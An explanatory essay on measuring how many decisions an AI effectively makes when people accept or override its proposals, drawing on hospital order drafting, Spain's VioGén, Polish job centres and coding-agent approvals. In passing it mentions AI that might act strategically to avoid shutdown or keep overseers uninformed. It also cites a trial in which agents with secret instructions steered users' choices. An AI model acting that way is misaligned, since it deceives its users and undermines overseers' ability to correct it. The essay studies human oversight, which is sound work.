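# Measuring how many decisions an AI makes when people accept or override its proposals

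## Who decides when an AI proposes and a person can say no?

In many workplaces, an AI now proposes an answer and a person accepts or changes it. The person has the right to decide, but someone who approves whatever the AI proposes leaves the decision to the AI. An approval looks the same whether or not the person considered the proposal. Measuring how often people leave the decision to the AI requires separating the right to decide from control over the outcome. Economists made this distinction for human organisations in the 1990s, and most of it also applies to AI proposals.

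Medical orders, the entries in a patient's record that set off a prescription, blood test or scan, are a good example of the problem. In February 2026 Epic, a maker of hospital record software, released a feature that records the conversation during a visit, drafts the doctor's note and queues orders. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* puts the company's share of the hospital market at 42%. The doctor's part is to "verify, edit as needed, and sign", according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*. Oracle's competing software fills in more of the order. It uses the patient's history, earlier orders, the physician's saved "favorites" and the organisation's standards to propose dosages and tests, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026). A physician must also approve these drafts, according to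 Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient which antibiotic she will prescribe, but not how long to take it. By the end of the visit, an AI has drafted an order for a seven-day course, and the doctor signs it. If five days would have been just as defensible, it is not obvious whether the doctor or the AI chose seven.

The seven-day order is a *proposal*, an option that an AI puts forward for a person to accept or override. It is also a *default*, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing or just confirms, because the doctor can sign it with one click but needs several to change the length. If she changes seven days to five, her choice is an *override*, a final choice that differs from the proposal. If the software left the length blank and required her to type a number before it accepted the order, she would face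 an *active choice*, a design with no preselected option.

An AI can propose something without making it the default. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes suggested orders as "memory aids". In the basic set-up, the doctor cannot place an order from the list of suggestions and has to copy the text or search for the order in the record system. A hospital can switch on an integration that matches each suggestion to an available order so the doctor can place it quickly. This integration brings the suggestion much closer to a default, even though its wording stays the same.

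### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their everyday example, a company's shareholders, board and top executives each have the right to say no but seldom use it. The shareholders barely control the board, the board defers to the executives, and the executives rubber-stamp the divisions' projects.

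Their model explains why this can be perfectly sensible. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one of them would be a disaster. The subordinate investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability *e*. The superior does her own investigating and learns the same with probability *E*. Each has a favourite project. Hers is worth *B* to her, and his is worth on average a fraction α of that, where α measures how far their interests agree (the paper's word is "congruence"). If she has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite and can ignore his suggestion. If only he has learned them, she approves what he suggests, since choosing blindly risks the disaster and his favourite is at least worth something to her. Her expected payoff is therefore

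*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her investigation.

The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority without any formal authority. They occur with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the superior investigates 30% of the proposals she receives, and that she and her subordinate favour the same project 80% of the time. She overrules him only when she is informed and they disagree, which is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6% of proposals. She approves the other 94%, but he controls the outcome only in the 70% she doesn't investigate. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate who knows that his favourite project will be rejected may never propose it.

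The model also predicts that a superior will investigate until the marginal cost equals (1 − *αe*)*B*, so she checks less when the subordinate is more capable or more like-minded. She also checks less when she is overloaded, because every extra subordinate raises the marginal cost of attending to each one. When the deadline is short, she takes a cursory look, or none, and approves.

### Where an AI differs from a subordinate

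The analogy holds in that a doctor with a full waiting room is overloaded and hurried, and the software has the whole conversation and the patient's record to work from. It is weaker in another respect, because the subordinate in the model is always informed when he makes a proposal, while people can defer to an AI that only seems informed. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) makes this point about "informal" authority, which can grow out of users' beliefs about a system's competence whether or not they are correct.

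A bigger difference is that the AI may have no interests of its own. The subordinate gets a private benefit from his favourite project, which is the only reason the superior loses anything by giving up control. An AI that drafts prescriptions need not gain anything from proposing seven days rather than five. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to this case. The AI spends no effort, finds the answer with probability *r*, and then recommends what the employer would want, while the human worker has interests of his own. If the AI has the final say, the worker's marginal gain from finding things out is (1 − *r*)*b*, where *b* is what he gets from his own favourite option. If he has the final say, it is (1 − *rβ*)*b*, where β is the fraction of *b* that the employer's favourite option gives him. Both expressions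 fall as *r* rises, so the worker makes less effort when the AI is better, even if he has the final say and the AI isn't scheming.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that a lack of interests does not make an AI neutral, because an agent with no ambition of its own is "a perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and its data. That may not be the employer. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has already set. An employer can change a troublesome subordinate's incentives or watch him more closely. If it rents a commercial model, it can rewrite the prompts but cannot redo the training.

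Park tested this on 20 two-option management scenarios, comparing versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer trains in values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The later version was substantially less able to switch its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. The evidence for closed commercial models is only indirect, since outsiders cannot compare the two versions. Still, the result means that influence attributed to the AI may really be the vendor's. In the hospital, it may also come from the organisation's standards, or even from the doctor's own saved favourites.

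Some AI systems might come to resemble the subordinate more closely than a drafting tool does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests using Aghion and Tirole's model for AI that acts strategically, for instance to avoid shutdown. What such a system expects the human to know then matters, as does its incentive to share the information the human would need to overrule it. Aghion and Tirole found that when interests diverge enough, a human subordinate does better by keeping his superior uninformed.

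### Defining the AI's share

In the model, real authority is easy to identify because the theorist knows who was informed. Nobody can see that in a clinic, so a usable definition has to rest on outcomes. *The AI's share* is the fraction of decisions whose outcome depends on what the AI proposed. In the antibiotic example, suppose the software had queued five days. The decision counts toward the AI's share if the patient would then have gone home with a five-day course, but not if the doctor would have prescribed seven days regardless.

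Changing the proposal is a different test from asking what the doctor would have done without the AI. Seven days may be her usual choice, in which case she and the software agree. But if she signed without reading, she would also have signed a five-day order, so the outcome still depended on the proposal. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a study of how supplied information sways a language model's answers, uses the same kind of test as taking away the AI. It removes one piece of information and checks whether the answer changes, so information that only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway counts as having no influence. By that standard, the seven-day order was the doctor's own if she would usually choose seven days. Changing the proposal is the better test of control because it shows what would have happened if the proposal had been worse.

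Who decides also depends on what else the AI might have proposed. A doctor who would not notice a proposal of five days instead of seven would probably notice one of ninety. The share of decisions the AI makes is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of alternative proposals. Each visit shows the doctor's response to only one proposal, so estimating the share requires many decisions, with proposals that vary at random.

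The definition leaves out whether the AI was right, so a perfect proposal and a terrible one can control the outcome equally. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. With the tool, the six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers. Six readers is a small group, but the tool plainly influenced them, and better software could have influenced them just as much while helping.

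The share also doesn't measure trust, at least as people report it. The Transmitter recounts another experiment, in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Doctors surveyed about how much they rely on the AI could similarly understate its influence.

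Blame is a separate matter. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the company executive Tony Bader, observes that a final signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for meaningful approval, under which the person must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Without those powers, approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may have to answer for outcomes beyond their control. Measuring the AI's share of decisions can inform an argument about who ought to answer for a bad prescription, but it cannot settle the argument, because a doctor who could have read the order and did not may well be at fault for not reading it.

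### Why the number matters

Employers have a practical reason to care who decides. Bader worries that staff who keep accepting machine output will lose the expertise they need to recognise exceptions, so the firm will run well in familiar conditions and badly when conditions change. He offers no data for this argument. Athey and colleagues make the concern more precise with a model. In their simplest worked example, where worker and employer want the same thing, an AI that finds the answer half the time gives the employer three-quarters of the payoff she would have had without it, because the worker's effort drops by half and the AI does not make up the difference. The example shows how a useful tool can make a team perform worse, although it favours humans by assuming that the worker never fails when working alone.

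Rules often require human approval, which is a problem for regulators because approval is easy to give. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, describes this problem at AI developers, where humans still authorise consequential steps such as deploying a new model. It warns that formal human authorisation "may not guarantee a human decision". It cites a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the figure does not measure the AI's share of the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose how often staff override flawed proposals that testers have planted on purpose.

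A person affected by a decision may want to know whether human judgement could have changed it. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) analyses a hiring process in which an AI ranks the applicants and a cut-off removes the lower part of the list. The managers who meet afterwards exercise real judgement, but only over the remaining applicants, and no human sees the rest. This is *agenda control*, influence over which questions and options reach a person, and a count of accepted and overridden proposals does not measure it.

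A large AI share of decisions is not bad in itself. People have faults as decision-makers too. Athey and colleagues mention a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender, and a lorry driver who would like to route the trip through a friend's town. In their model, α is the fraction of the employer's best payoff that the worker's favourite option delivers. If the AI's chance of finding the right answer is at least α, the employer should give it the decision outright, however hard the worker would have tried. The stakes also matter. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* recommends delegating routine and reversible actions broadly and keeping stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones. By that rule, a hospital might let software decide the length of a repeat prescription for skin cream, but still want to know if software were also deciding chemotherapy doses.

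## What can records of accepted and overridden proposals show?

Software that makes proposals to people can log what it proposed, what the person chose and when. The easiest number to get from such a log is the *acceptance rate*, the fraction of proposals that become the final choice. It doesn't distinguish people who would have chosen the same thing anyway from people who went along with what was already on the screen.

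Suppose a town council uses an AI in two offices. In the parking office, it proposes whether to cancel a disputed fine. In the housing office, it proposes whether an applicant should get priority for a flat. Staff in both offices accept 95% of the proposals. Suppose we also knew what they would have decided without a proposal. Most parking disputes are obvious, so the parking staff would have chosen the proposed option 94% of the time. Housing cases are harder, and the housing staff would have chosen it only 60% of the time. The 94% and 60% are the offices' *baseline agreement*, the fraction of cases in which the person would have chosen the proposed option without seeing any proposal.

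| Per 1,000 decisions | Parking office | Housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would have chosen the proposed answer anyway | 940 | 600 |
| Staff would have chosen differently, but accepted | 10 | 350 |
| Staff overrode the proposal | 50 | 50 |

The parking and housing offices' logs each contain 950 acceptances and 50 overrides, yet the proposals changed about 1% of decisions in the parking office and 35% in the housing office. These percentages assume that nobody rejects a proposal she would have chosen unprompted. If some people do, the proposals changed more decisions. Judging from the acceptance rate alone, baseline agreement could be anywhere from zero to 95%, so the proposals could have changed anywhere from 95% of decisions to none.

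The 1% and 35% figures understate the AI's share of the decisions. If *a* is the acceptance rate and *b* is baseline agreement, people give way on (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the proposals they would not have chosen themselves. This fraction is one in six for the parking staff and seven in eight for the housing staff. In the 940 parking cases where the AI proposed what the staff wanted, they might also have given way if it had proposed the opposite. If staff would give way as often in those cases as in the others, the AI's share is about 17% in parking and 88% in housing. That assumption is doubtful because people probably disagree with the AI mostly on close calls, where giving way is easy. Testing it requires changing the proposals at random.

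### The 95% figure from Spain

An often-quoted acceptance rate from actual use comes from the Spanish police. Since 2007 they have used VioGén, software that estimates how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. An officer goes through a form with the woman and marks which of several dozen risk indicators are present. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. The level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button or a guard on her house, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

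Officers keep the software's risk level in 95% of cases, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms. On its web page about the audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas concludes from this that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Sanz Gallardo likewise infers in *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) that human oversight has become a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, more cautiously offers two explanations for the 95% in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Officers may trust the tool, or they may not be exercising much judgement of their own.

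Under both readings, the decisions belong to the AI's share. An officer who adopts a level because she trusts the software would also have adopted a different level if the software had proposed it, just as an inattentive officer would. The officers would be deciding if they judged the danger for themselves and arrived at the same level. This must happen in some cases, because most cases fall into a few levels. By Eticas's figures, 87% of active cases in 2021 were in the lowest two of the five levels, and two people assigning levels at random in the 2021 proportions would agree 39% of the time. Officers who have just interviewed the woman would presumably match the software more often than that, but the 95% figure doesn't show how much more often.

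The 95% figure is also old. Eticas had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona. The interior ministry has revised the form since then, and a reform that took effect on 30 June 2025 abolished the lowest risk level. Sanz Gallardo still cites the figure in the present tense and credits it to the Eticas audit.

The procedure also lets officers raise the level but not lower it, a rule kept in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the interior ministry's current protocol. An officer who thinks the software has set the level too high has to leave it unchanged, and her disagreement is counted as an acceptance.

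Officers also supply the answers the software uses. To reduce the number of "don't know" answers, the protocol lets them redo the form as often as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version counts. But an officer who expected "medium" and got "low" could also reconsider a few answers until the level changed. The officer would then appear to agree with the software after overruling it. One answer could be enough in a case near the threshold between low and medium, which was 21.886 points in an earlier version of the form.

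A change in the acceptance rate can be more informative than the rate itself. Eticas, citing Estévez Mendoza (2020), reports that officers relied on the automatic level more when the pandemic increased their workload. If the cases were much the same as before, baseline agreement should have stayed about the same, and the extra acceptances would be deference. But the pandemic may well have changed the cases, because it kept couples at home together.

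All of this applies to RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalan prisons. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that people change its results in less than 5% of cases and concludes that RisCanvi runs with minimal human intervention. The conclusion may be right, but that percentage alone isn't enough to support it.

### Clerks who could not easily say no

Polish job centres had an even higher acceptance rate. Between 2014 and 2019, they sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using personal data and a computer-based interview that a clerk conducted. According to GISWatch, each item scored 0 to 8 points, and the total determined the profile and the kinds of help a person could apply for. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

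Clerks would have agreed with the algorithm some of the time even without assessing each case. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 65% of the unemployed were in the middle profile, so a clerk who assigned everybody to it would have matched the algorithm about two times in three. The working conditions also suggest that many clerks had little freedom to disagree. The EDPS lists heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) groups the factors that shape this oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

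Where a manager had banned overrides, the acceptance rate measured whether clerks obeyed the manager. The clerks could have disagreed with half the profiles and the log would have looked the same. The algorithm still made nearly all the decisions in such an office. Because this was the result of the manager's rule, training the clerks to spot bad profiles would not have changed it.

As in Spain, staff had some influence over the inputs. HIIG gives the example of a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, which sounded open but had 22 fixed answers. Someone had to match what the person said to one of these answers, and a count of changed profiles doesn't capture any judgement used in making that choice.

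### When people stop being asked

Coding agents add a complication, because the user can switch the approvals off. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, asks the user by default to approve each action. A user can also let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looks at how this changes with experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. By about 750 sessions the figure is above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions behind them. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from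 the user and the next.)

These two trends are consistent with each other. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt the agent, because they can stop it by refusing the next request, but someone who has stopped approving steps has to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore be replacing advance checks with monitoring the agent as it works, which is not obviously a weaker form of control.

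The data don't show whether it is weaker. Anthropic calls the trend a steady accumulation of trust, but also notes that users may just be setting the product up the way they like it. The people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those who liked the agent from the start. An interruption might correct a serious mistake or only add a detail the user forgot. The 9% is also not comparable with the 5% of risk levels that Spanish officers raised, because one turn can contain many actions.

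Counting approvals is misleading here. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes a 93% approval rate in its discussion of agent permissions, but such a rate covers only the requests that users still see. Suppose a user who has always approved harmless actions tells the agent to stop asking about them. She now sees only risky requests and refuses a larger share of what she sees, so her approval rate falls even though she has handed more decisions to the agent.

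A log's usefulness also depends on how much of the work it covers. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code user from one request to the next. In its data on other companies' agents, it has to analyse each action in isolation, so it cannot tell whether somebody later undid an action.

### What else is in the log

Records can show how long people spend on each decision. Cigna, an American health insurer, uses software to flag claims for refusal, and its doctors sign the refusals. ProPublica reported in March 2023, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting fifty refusals took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures,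 and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

A doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors cannot have examined these claims individually. This is about as strong as log evidence gets, but it doesn't show what they would have decided after reading the files. If the software was only catching plain mismatches between a diagnosis and a procedure, they might have refused nearly all the same claims. Baseline agreement would then be high. The software's share of the decisions would also be high, because the doctors would have refused a valid claim in the same batch too. Cigna's reply is about harm to patients, which is a separate question from who decided.

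Long review times prove much less, since a file can sit open while the doctor takes a phone call. No single threshold in seconds would work either. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photo shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

*Differences between reviewers.* Suppose the housing office assigns files at random, and one officer overrides 1% of proposals while another overrides 15%. Then at least 14% of the outcomes depend on which officer gets the file. This is solid evidence of human influence, but it doesn't show which officer is reading the files properly, since the one who overrides 15% might just be stubborn. If every officer overrides 5%, they could all be careful, or they could all be following the same hint from a manager.

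It matters whether a percentage refers to cases or officers. Eticas writes in one place that officers keep VioGén's level in 95% of cases, and in another that 95% of officers leave the level alone. Under the first figure, every officer might raise the level in one case in twenty, whereas under the second, the other 5% of officers make all the increases.

When someone edits only part of a proposal, the number of overrides recorded depends on the unit counted. A doctor might shorten an AI's proposed seven-day course of antibiotics to five days but keep the drug, dose and frequency. A hospital that counts orders will record one override, while one that counts fields will record three acceptances and one override. Counting changed characters is worse, because a doctor can reword a sentence of instructions without affecting the treatment, or turn 5 mg into 50 mg with one keystroke.

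An override can also conceal influence. Suppose a police officer would have rated a woman's risk as high without seeing VioGén's rating. The software proposes low, and the officer raises it to medium. The log records an override, even though the software's proposal lowered the officer's rating by one level.

Counting overrides of proposals that turned out to be wrong is, in principle, the most useful measure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers override 50. If they catch 45 of the wrong ones, they are clearly reading the proposals. If they catch two or three, they are doing no better than if they had picked at random. The override rate is 5% in both cases.

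Finding out which proposals were wrong is difficult. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts that in 2022 VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis in which 55 of 247 women murdered after a police assessment had been rated at low or negligible risk. Because officers cannot lower a level, the software must have proposed low or negligible in all 55 cases, and no officer raised any of them to medium.

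It is hard to say how damning that is. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that about one woman in ten thousand is killed after reporting. Because these killings are so rare, some will follow ratings that were reasonable on the facts available. The count also leaves out successful overrides. If an officer raised the level and the extra protection prevented an attack, nobody can tell afterwards that the software had been wrong.

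An employer can measure how often people catch errors by planting some. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes how Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments and tells the operators whether they caught them. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing staff at AI companies in the same way, with deliberately flawed proposals. The resulting catch rate covers only the planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the AI's own.

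### Why not require a minimum number of overrides?

Requiring reviewers to override at least, say, 5% of proposals would be a poor way for a regulator to respond to acceptance rates of 95% or 99%. The parking office and the housing office would both meet that requirement, although the AI changes 35 times as many decisions in one as in the other.

The right number of overrides depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer has to override 5% of proposals. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error still has to reject another 3% that were fine. If it errs in 20%, she can meet the quota and let three-quarters of the errors through. She can also meet it without reading anything, by making trivial edits or rejecting proposals where nobody will complain.

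Targets affect how reviewers work. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, generated debt notices for people on welfare, and staff were supposed to check them. The EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review, partly because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. An override quota would encourage reviewers to override more proposals, but it would also reward volume over accuracy.

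Using a uniform percentage also ignores the stakes. The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention recommends tailoring oversight to the context and keeping it proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust checks for high-risk processing and lighter ones elsewhere. The override rate is more useful as a warning sign than as a target. If overrides in the housing office halve in the month that the caseload doubles, somebody should read fifty of the accepted files.

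## How can changing the proposal reveal the AI's share?

Comparing what people choose after different proposals in an ordinary log does not correct for baseline agreement. If the parking staff accept 95% of each kind of proposal, they cancel 95% of the fines that the AI proposes to cancel and 5% of those it proposes to uphold, a gap of 90 points. The gap would still be 88 points if they never saw a proposal, because the AI mostly proposes cancelling fines that the staff would cancel anyway.

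The remedy is to choose the proposal at random, at least in some cases, and see whether the final choices change with it. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a paper on policies that encourage a treatment without imposing it, similarly distinguishes a truly randomised recommendation from the output of a predictive model. Only the randomised recommendation can serve as an *instrument*, a source of chance variation that lets researchers separate cause from coincidence, because the model recommends the same thing whenever it gets the same case.

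### Four ways to respond

Suppose a hospital's software can propose seven days of an antibiotic (option A) or five (option B). Both are medically sound, and a coin flip picks which one the doctor sees. Each case then belongs to one of four response types. (The letters *a* and *b* now stand for two of these types, not for acceptance and baseline agreement.)

| Response type | Fraction of cases | Choice if A is proposed | Choice if B is proposed |
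|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | *a* | A | A |
| Always B | *b* | B | B |
| Follows the proposal | *f* | A | B |
| Defies the proposal | *d* | B | A |

A type describes a single case, because the same doctor might insist on seven days for one patient and sign whatever is on the screen for the next. Nobody can tell which type a particular case is, but the coin flip gives both groups about the same mix of types, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the proposal.

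When the software proposes A, the doctor chooses A in the always-A cases and the following cases, which make up *a* + *f*. When it proposes B, she chooses A in the always-A cases and the defying ones, which make up *a* + *d*. The *flip rate* is the probability of choosing A when A is proposed, minus the probability of choosing A when B is proposed:

(*a* + *f*) − (*a* + *d*) = *f* − *d*.

The always-A cases cancel out, so it no longer matters how often the doctor would have agreed with the software anyway.

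The coin also rescues the acceptance rate. Half the time the software proposes A, and the doctor accepts in *a* + *f* of cases. The other half it proposes B, and she accepts in *b* + *f*. The average is (*a* + *b* + 2*f*)/2, and because the four fractions add up to 1, this equals

(1 + *f* − *d*)/2.

When a coin flip decides which option the AI proposes, the flip rate is twice the acceptance rate, minus 100 points. A doctor who ignores the software will still match the coin half the time, so an acceptance rate of 50% means a flip rate of zero. An acceptance rate of 95% would mean a flip rate of 90 points. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial behind the 86% figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. In that trial, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options each analyst's AI agent favoured, so the 86% converts to a flip rate of 72 points.

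### People who do the opposite

The outcome depends on the proposal both when people follow it and when they defy it. The AI's share is therefore *f* + *d*, while the flip rate is *f* − *d*, and the two are equal only if nobody defies. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, essentially assume that nobody does. They borrow this assumption from the statistics of medical trials in which some patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. In their main example, a manager decides whom to hire with an algorithm's help, and a recommendation to hire can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. They argue that defiance needs a special reason, such as a badly designed algorithm or a manager with adversarial incentives.

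That seems right for a doctor signing orders between patients. It is less safe where an employer rewards disagreement. A reviewer who must override 5% of proposals might reject one she would have chosen herself, and might also have rejected the opposite proposal in the same case.

Defiance can hide the AI's influence. If people follow the proposal in 30% of cases and defy it in another 30%, the flip rate is zero, although 60% of outcomes depend on the proposal. The flip rate is therefore a minimum for the AI's share, and the same data give a maximum. For example, people might choose A in 80% of cases when the AI proposes A and in 30% when it proposes B, for a flip rate of 50 points. They choose B in only 20% of cases when the AI proposes A, so they defy the proposal in at most 20% of cases. If they do defy it in 20%, the flip rate of 50 points means they follow it in 70%, and the AI's share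 is 90%. Unless we assume that nobody defies the proposal, we know only that the share lies between 50% and 90%.

An employer can look for defiers by calculating the flip rate separately for each team or kind of case. A team with a clearly negative rate must contain defiers. A positive rate everywhere is reassuring but doesn't prove there are none.

### Removing the proposal is a different test

Add a third group of cases, in which people see no proposal and make an active choice. Suppose they choose A 45% of the time. If nobody defies, and if people who would choose the same option under either proposal would also choose it without one, the three rates (80%, 45% and 30%) divide all cases into four groups.

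| Fraction of cases | A proposed | No proposal | B proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | A | A |
| 15% | A | A | B |
| 35% | A | B | B |
| 20% | B | B | B |

The AI's share is 50%, the sum of the two middle rows. Proposing A changes 35% of decisions from what people would have chosen alone, and proposing B changes 15%.

If the AI in use always proposes A, switching it off might change 35% of decisions, while replacing it with a model that always proposes B might change 50%. The difference is the 15% of cases in which people would choose A unprompted but would accept B if the AI proposed it. A hospital deciding whether to keep the software needs the 35% figure, because it compares using the software with having none. The 50% figure shows how many decisions could change if the vendor changes the model or the model starts making errors.

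The third group can also be used to test the shortcut of assuming that people would give way as often where they agree with the AI as where they disagree. People would have chosen B in 55% of cases, and they give way to a proposal of A in 35 out of those 55, or 64%. They would have chosen A in the other 45%, and they give way to a proposal of B in 15 out of those 45, or 33%. The shortcut would have put the AI's share at 64% instead of 50%.

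Some of the AI's influence shows up only when people get no proposal. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a response they call "change", in which a person decides one way without a recommendation and the opposite way with either recommendation. For example, a manager who would otherwise accept an applicant might treat any recommendation from the software as a warning sign and reject the applicant. Swapping the recommendation would then have no effect, but removing it would change the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that neither change nor defiance occurs, but an employer with three groups can partly check this. If people chose A more often without a proposal than under either proposal, at least some of them would have to be showing change or defiance.

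Researchers have run experiments with three groups, though the best example used a paper form and no AI. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 132 patients who had incurable lung and chest diseases. Each received an advance directive, a document that records what care a person wants if they later can't decide for themselves. One version had comfort-oriented care already marked with an X, another had life-extending care marked, and a third had nothing marked. Among patients who returned the form, 77% chose comfort when it was the default, 61% when there was no default, and 43% when life extension was the default. The flip rate is 34 points, with 16 from the comfort default and 18 from the life-extension default.

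With only 94 usable forms, the margin of error on that flip rate is more than 20 points. More than a quarter of the patients also never returned a form. Counting all of them as not having chosen comfort reduces the flip rate to 19 points, which is surely too low but shows how much the estimate depends on the missing patients.

The form with nothing marked was not entirely neutral either. It listed comfort care first, and people tend to choose whatever comes first. *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a similar trial with Chinese cancer patients, paired each default form with a matching form that had no default. Life-extending care was chosen by 58% of patients on one no-default form and 37% on the other. Judging by the percentages, each form had about 43 patients, so some of that gap could be chance. Still, the "no proposal" rate evidently depends on which blank form people are given.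 The flip rate between the two default forms was 33 points, close to the rate in Halpern and colleagues' trial.

People who have worked with an AI may decide differently once it is gone than they would if they had never used it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave clinicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and withheld the AI's advice on one randomly selected case per clinician. This is an efficient way to observe unaided decisions, but a clinician who has had help with other cases may put less effort into the unaided one, or may have picked up an idea from the AI. For this reason, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) treats losing the AI and never having had it as separate conditions. An employer who wants to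 know how people decide when they have never had the AI needs to observe people who have not used it.

Where leaving the proposal out is impossible, researchers have tried to estimate the missing rate from the other two. The simplest way is to average them, which in the example above would give 55%, when the true figure is 45%. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start instead from people who choose the same thing under both framings. In the example, these are the top and bottom rows, where 30 out of 50 people choose A. That gives 60%, which is even further off, because the followers in the example have different preferences from the people whose choices don't change. Goldin and Reck state that generalizing from one group to the whole population requires knowing how preferences relate to susceptibility.

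*Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses the speed of people's answers. If people who truly want the default accept it quickly, while those who merely go along take longer, there should be a cut-off time at which the share who quickly accept one default and the share who quickly accept the other add up to 100%. Each share would then be the people who prefer that option. The method assumes that accepting takes equally long whichever option is the default.

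The paper tests this on an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, who asked about 600 people whether they intended to get a COVID-19 vaccination. The share who stayed unvaccinated was 34.2% when the default was no appointment, 30.3% when the default was an appointment, and 33.5% when there was no default. Response times predicted 33.8% for the group without a default, which was closer than the predictions from averaging or Goldin and Reck's approach. I think this is weak evidence, because the results under the two defaults differ by only 4 points, and with about 200 people per group the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points.

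### Numbers and longer lists

A doctor can adjust a proposed number as well as accept or reject it. For choices like this, the equivalent of the flip rate is *pass-through*, the change in the final number per unit change in the proposed number. If courses average seven days when the software proposes seven, and six days when it proposes five, then a two-day change in the proposal changes the average by one day, and pass-through is 0.5.

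Two different hospitals could produce that number. In one, half the doctors copy the proposal and the other half always prescribe seven days. In the other, every doctor prefers seven days but compromises on six when the software proposes five. The AI's share is 50% in the first hospital and 100% in the second, where every order depends on the proposal, though it changes by only a day. A hospital has to look at its individual orders to tell which case it is in. When the software proposes five days, the first hospital's orders are split between five and seven days, while the second's are all for six.

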